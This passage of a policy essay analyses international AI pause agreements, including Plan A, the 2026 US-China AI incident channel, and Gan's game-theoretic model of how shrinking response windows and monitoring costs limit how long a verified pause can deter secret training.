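Plan A would reduce the danger from hidden chips by greatly increasing the number of declared ones. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies rapid AI progress, calls the extra compute "dry tinder". Governments would prevent developers from using it for the most dangerous research while the deal held, but developers could quickly redirect it to that research if the deal collapsed.

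A party with 20 million declared H100-equivalents, a tenth of the scenario's total for 2029, could complete the frontier run in the earlier example in 50 days, while the hidden stock of 500,000 would need five and a half years. Openly withdrawing from the deal could therefore produce the same model faster than cheating. The other parties would notice immediately, but their most likely response would be to start similar runs, which would restart the race the deal was meant to prevent.

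One alternative would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. A commenter who worked on the AI Futures Project's scenario thinks this alone could add 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project considers such a version a serious competitor to the published plan and thinks it might be easier to enforce. Restricting supply would leave fewer chips to redirect, and probably fewer to hide. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents instead of 200 million, a hidden share of 0.25% would be 50,000 instead of 500,000.

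The disadvantage is that hidden chips would become more useful as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after about two years 50,000 chips would match the training power of 500,000 today. Whether limiting chips or algorithms leaves more time therefore depends on how quickly methods spread and how much limiting chips would slow research.

Kokotajlo also takes seriously a much longer halt, which the scenario calls Plan S, and says it might be better than Plan A. Plan S would avoid building up a large reserve of compute, but it would have to keep working for decades. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that an agreement that long may fail. World leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project will build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

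### What the United States and China have agreed

No agreement in force in late 2026 limits AI training in either of these ways. The closest the US and Chinese governments have come is a proposal to talk about risks and warn each other of incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. He left American export controls on chips out of it.

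After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments confirmed the plan. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. The two sides would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. The next exchange would be in November.

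In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He suggests an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country as one likely case. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations currently allow.

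On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. Public reports do not show whether the November exchange took place or whether the incident channel is working.

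Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this commitment. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

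The incident channel could save time in a dispute over covert training, because a government that found a suspicious site could use it to ask for an explanation. But the channel relies on each side to report its own incidents, and a violator would not report a run it was trying to hide. It also sets no limit on training and gives nobody a right to count chips or inspect data centres.

VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported him saying that he and Xi both want regulations.

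Competition over chips could also make them harder to count in the future. In the week of the summit, the United States tightened its checks on chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips elsewhere. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to develop its own. Plan A would trace many existing chips through the records of Nvidia and TSMC. The more chips China makes for itself, the more the United States would have to rely on Chinese records to know how many exist.

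## A model in which the response window shrinks

Plan A would halt frontier development for five years, and the MIRI proposal could last for decades. An agreement that leaves enough time for a response when it begins may no longer leave enough two years later. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows that this could happen to a pause between two countries even if both comply and neither gains on the other. In his main example, the two governments would stop paying for enough monitoring to deter cheating after about 19 months.

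### How the follower catches up

The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Capability runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances in two ways:

monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. The constant δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, 10.6% in the baseline. The follower's own research depends on its compute and on how capable its AI already is. At first, this research supplies only 19% of the follower's progress, about as much as the leader could achieve with 1.7% of the leader's compute.

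If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it. Diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains, so it slows as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. In a simplified version where own research adds a constant amount a each month and the initial gap is G,

catch-up time = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a)

Suppose a follower has stayed six months behind the leader and needs 12 months to catch up once the leader halts. By this formula, it closes the first half of the gap in a little under four months and the second half in a little over eight.

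The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are inputs taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. These are judgements, and the MIRI researchers' estimate of the catch-up time is only about six months. The large role of diffusion follows from the same inputs, so it is no better established than they are. In the simplified version, diffusion would supply 94% of the follower's initial progress if the lead were four months, and 58% if it were eight.

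### Why catch-up time falls during a pause

Suppose both countries pause and the follower then resumes in secret. The leader still has a lead when it restarts only if

detection time + implementation delay < catch-up time

The implementation delay is the time the leader needs to restart development after a finding. If the pause is due to end sooner than that, the delay is just the time left in the pause. Apart from this exception, the inequality is the timeliness condition with catching up as the deadline. The response window is Gan's term for catch-up time minus the implementation delay.

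He assumes that both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause and that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research would run twice as fast after a year. The gap between the two countries' best models stays the same, since neither has trained a better one. But a secret programme that starts a year into the pause catches up in 8.61 months instead of 12, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.74 months.

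Extra compute does not speed up diffusion, so catch-up time falls by less than half each year. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would start with a shorter catch-up time, which would also shrink faster, from 6.0 months to about 3.3 in the first year.

A fixed standard for detection therefore becomes too weak as the pause goes on. Suppose inspectors commit to finding any breach within a year, which is fast enough at the start of the pause. If the follower resumes in month 12 of a 24-month pause and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have met their standard, but the follower overtook the leader about six weeks before they found out. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time, scheduling an earlier restart or adding other safeguards.

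### How much monitoring deters a breach

Tighter standards cost more, so the next step is to work out how much the governments would be willing to pay for them. At a review date, the two countries agree on a level of monitoring, and each pays its share in advance. Each then chooses whether to comply or advance in secret. If one cheats, monitoring produces a finding at a rate of m per month, the detection rate used in earlier sections. A finding within the response window lets the other country restart, and both then race. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a country before it pays for monitoring.

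| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other does not respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.6 |

Gan gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4. A country that advances without a response from the other gets all the control. If both pause or both race, they share it equally. Active development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, for example, each country's payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

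Compared with complying, a country gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if the other country finds out in time. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%. Iklé's argument suggested that a violator loses nothing if the response only restores the balance. In this model the violator does lose, because the restored balance is a race that is dangerous and expensive for both sides. The other country would still restart, since racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6.

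With a response window of w months, the chance of a timely finding is 1 − e^(−mw). It reaches 32% when

m = ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

The number 0.383 measures how tempting a breach is. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, deterring a breach requires a detection rate of 0.0319 per month. At that rate, a breach that continued indefinitely would go undetected for 31 months on average.

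Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so the most monitoring either country would accept is 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The minimum needed to deter cheating reaches that level when the window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. Catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

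Even before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Racing remains a stable outcome throughout, because a country that expects the other to race does better by racing too.

The date matters because much of the benefit comes from pausing for longer. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month mutual pause lowers this to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. But these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the capability scale. If the other country's development remains dangerous until that country also reaches the top, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79%.

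### Deterring a breach and stopping one

With just enough monitoring to deter a breach, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. This much monitoring would discourage a government with the assumed payoffs, but it would give little protection against one that values control more highly or underestimates the chance of discovery.

To hold the chance of success to 10%, the parties would need ln(10) ÷ w findings a month, which is 0.19 at the start of the pause. This is six times the rate needed for deterrence and about three and a half times the rate they would pay for. The first three columns of the table are Gan's results, and the other two follow from the same formulas.

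| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings a month to deter | Findings a month to hold success to 10% | Chance of success at the highest affordable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 0.19 | 51% |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 0.22 | 57% |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.044 | 0.27 | 62% |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 0.32 | 67% |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.40 | 73% |

Even if both countries spent everything they stood to gain on monitoring, a breach on the first day would succeed about half the time. To make the 10% standard affordable, the cost of monitoring per unit of m would have to fall from 27 to below 8 at the start, and to below 4 by month 24.

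### What moves the date

The next table shows how long the pause could last if one part of the example changed. All the dates are based on a planned pause of 36 months.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
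| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and no diffusion | Never possible |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |

If monitoring costs half as much, month 31.8 is only the end of the example, because a breach after that could not succeed before the scheduled restart.

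Joint safety research helps the agreement last longer without slowing a secret programme. Gan supposes that both countries do as much safety research as the leader for as long as they comply. In his simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, both countries will pay more for monitoring, and a response window of 5.44 months is enough. However, the agreement lasts longer mostly because it needs less deterrence, so it would also be easier to cheat. At the new threshold, a breach would succeed about 73% of the time.

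The response window is shorter from the start if the rival is more equal. A follower with the leader's compute and no help from diffusion would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough and the agreement could at least start. If the two countries had equally capable AI, any secret progress would put one of them ahead immediately, so Gan asks how large a lead would have to be to matter. The pause can last until month 12.4 if a breach is decisive only after the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed development, but it can't begin if six months is enough.

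The leader may cheat too. In the main example, the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader, even though the leader's compute is also growing. If that window shrank as well, and 12 months of full-speed progress were decisive, the limit would again be month 12.4.

Policies that slow the follower would lengthen the initial catch-up time. Halving diffusion, for instance through better security at the leader's laboratories, would raise it from 12 months to 14.9 months, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter would raise it to 13.5 months. The calculation doesn't include the cost of either policy.

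### The chosen payoffs

Gan states that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. His cost of monitoring is equally arbitrary, and it largely determines when the pause ends. The 18.9 months is therefore best read as an illustration of how the model's parts fit together.

The game's risks of catastrophe matter just as much, and they differ from those in his own simulations, where racing carries an 80% risk and a full 36-month pause carries 2.3%. If the game used those figures, the leader would at first rather let the follower advance than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breach. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first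 day, but the pause is worth less. Cooperation is then possible for only 0.1 months, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

Monitoring would be unnecessary if the governments thought that a country advancing alone ran a 35% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%. An unanswered breach would then be worth 2.45, slightly less than the 2.5 from complying, so neither would want to cheat as long as it expected the other to comply. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which also models two states that can race or pause, calculates the levels of cost at which each choice becomes the better one. The stability of a pause may therefore depend more on how much governments fear their own AI than on the details of inspection.

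Doubling the length of a full-speed programme from 18 months to 36 moves the last possible date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1, because Gan readjusts the model so that, at the start, the follower still needs 12 months to catch up.

### Whether hidden compute would grow

The window shrinks because the follower's secret programme benefits from all the compute that has accumulated since the pause began. This assumption is reasonable if the follower can divert its main data centres without anyone noticing. It is less reasonable if inspectors monitor those sites and the follower can use only a hidden stock of chips. If Plan A's controls on new chips worked, that stock would not grow, and the follower's catch-up time in the model would stay the same throughout the pause.

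Better algorithms could still shorten the response window, unless the pause also restricted research. If algorithmic gains helped research as much as extra chips do, a threefold gain each year would have nearly the same effect as the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Gan assumes.

Growth in declared compute matters more if a party leaves the agreement openly and uses the "dry tinder" that worried Davidson. To guard against this, Plan A includes what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction.

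### Findings, delays and the meaning of being overtaken

Every finding in the game is true, public and immediately clear. In practice, confirming a signal would use up part of the response window.

False findings could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. If monitoring produced one false finding every 100 months on average, the chance of at least one during a 36-month pause would be about 30%. If governments responded to each finding by ending the pause, they would be in a race for no reason. Gan acknowledges that false findings could make cooperation harder, and adds that the prospect of repeated renewals could make it easier.

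In the game, governments can also buy as high a detection rate as they like at a constant price. This assumption is doubtful for hidden sites, because extra satellite images may reveal nothing new.

In the main example, the leader restarts research on the day of the finding. At the baseline cost of monitoring, any delay longer than about five months would make the agreement impossible from the start, because it would leave a window shorter than 6.89 months. A four-month delay would leave enough time only until around month 4. Construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar halted at least two years and eight months after the firm American finding. Restarting research should be quicker, since it doesn't need the violator's consent, but a government would still have to accept the evidence and decide to abandon a pause it had wanted.

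The example also treats the moment when the follower overtakes the leader as decisive, although the model gives little reason to. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months. The follower moves ahead, but then has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at the same level of capability. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the capability scale first, in month 39.6. Gan accepts that the follower's breach would not be decisive if reaching the top first were what mattered. His deadline makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it before either side reached the top.

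Governments worried about dangerous models might choose yet another deadline. If the follower cheats and catches up, it has only what the leader had when the pause began, so the new danger comes only after it has caught up. But if the leader cheats, its next successful training run may produce a model more capable than any permitted one.

### Setting the pause by breakout time

One way to avoid a shrinking window is to set a target breakout time and adjust the limits to preserve it. *AI breakout time* (2026), a LessWrong post inspired by the Iran deal, proposes setting the highest permitted capability so that a well-resourced violator would need two to three years to reach a dangerous level. Estimates could be badly wrong, so the target is long enough to give confidence of at least one year. If a better algorithm leaked, the authority running the pause could lower the permitted capability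 or the number of chips that anyone may hold.

Deterrence would then require far fewer findings. With the payoffs in Gan's example, a constant three-year window would need only about 0.011 a month, a fifth of the highest sustainable rate. Stopping most breaches would still be difficult. Even at the highest sustainable rate, the window would have to be about 41 months to hold a breach's chance of success to 10%, and that is longer than the proposed target.

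Keeping breakout time constant could also mean giving up existing models. *AI breakout time* suggests destroying the weights of the most capable ones, including GPT-6. That would lengthen breakout time only if nobody kept a copy, which is hard to prove. Lower limits on chips would also not affect a hidden stock of chips.
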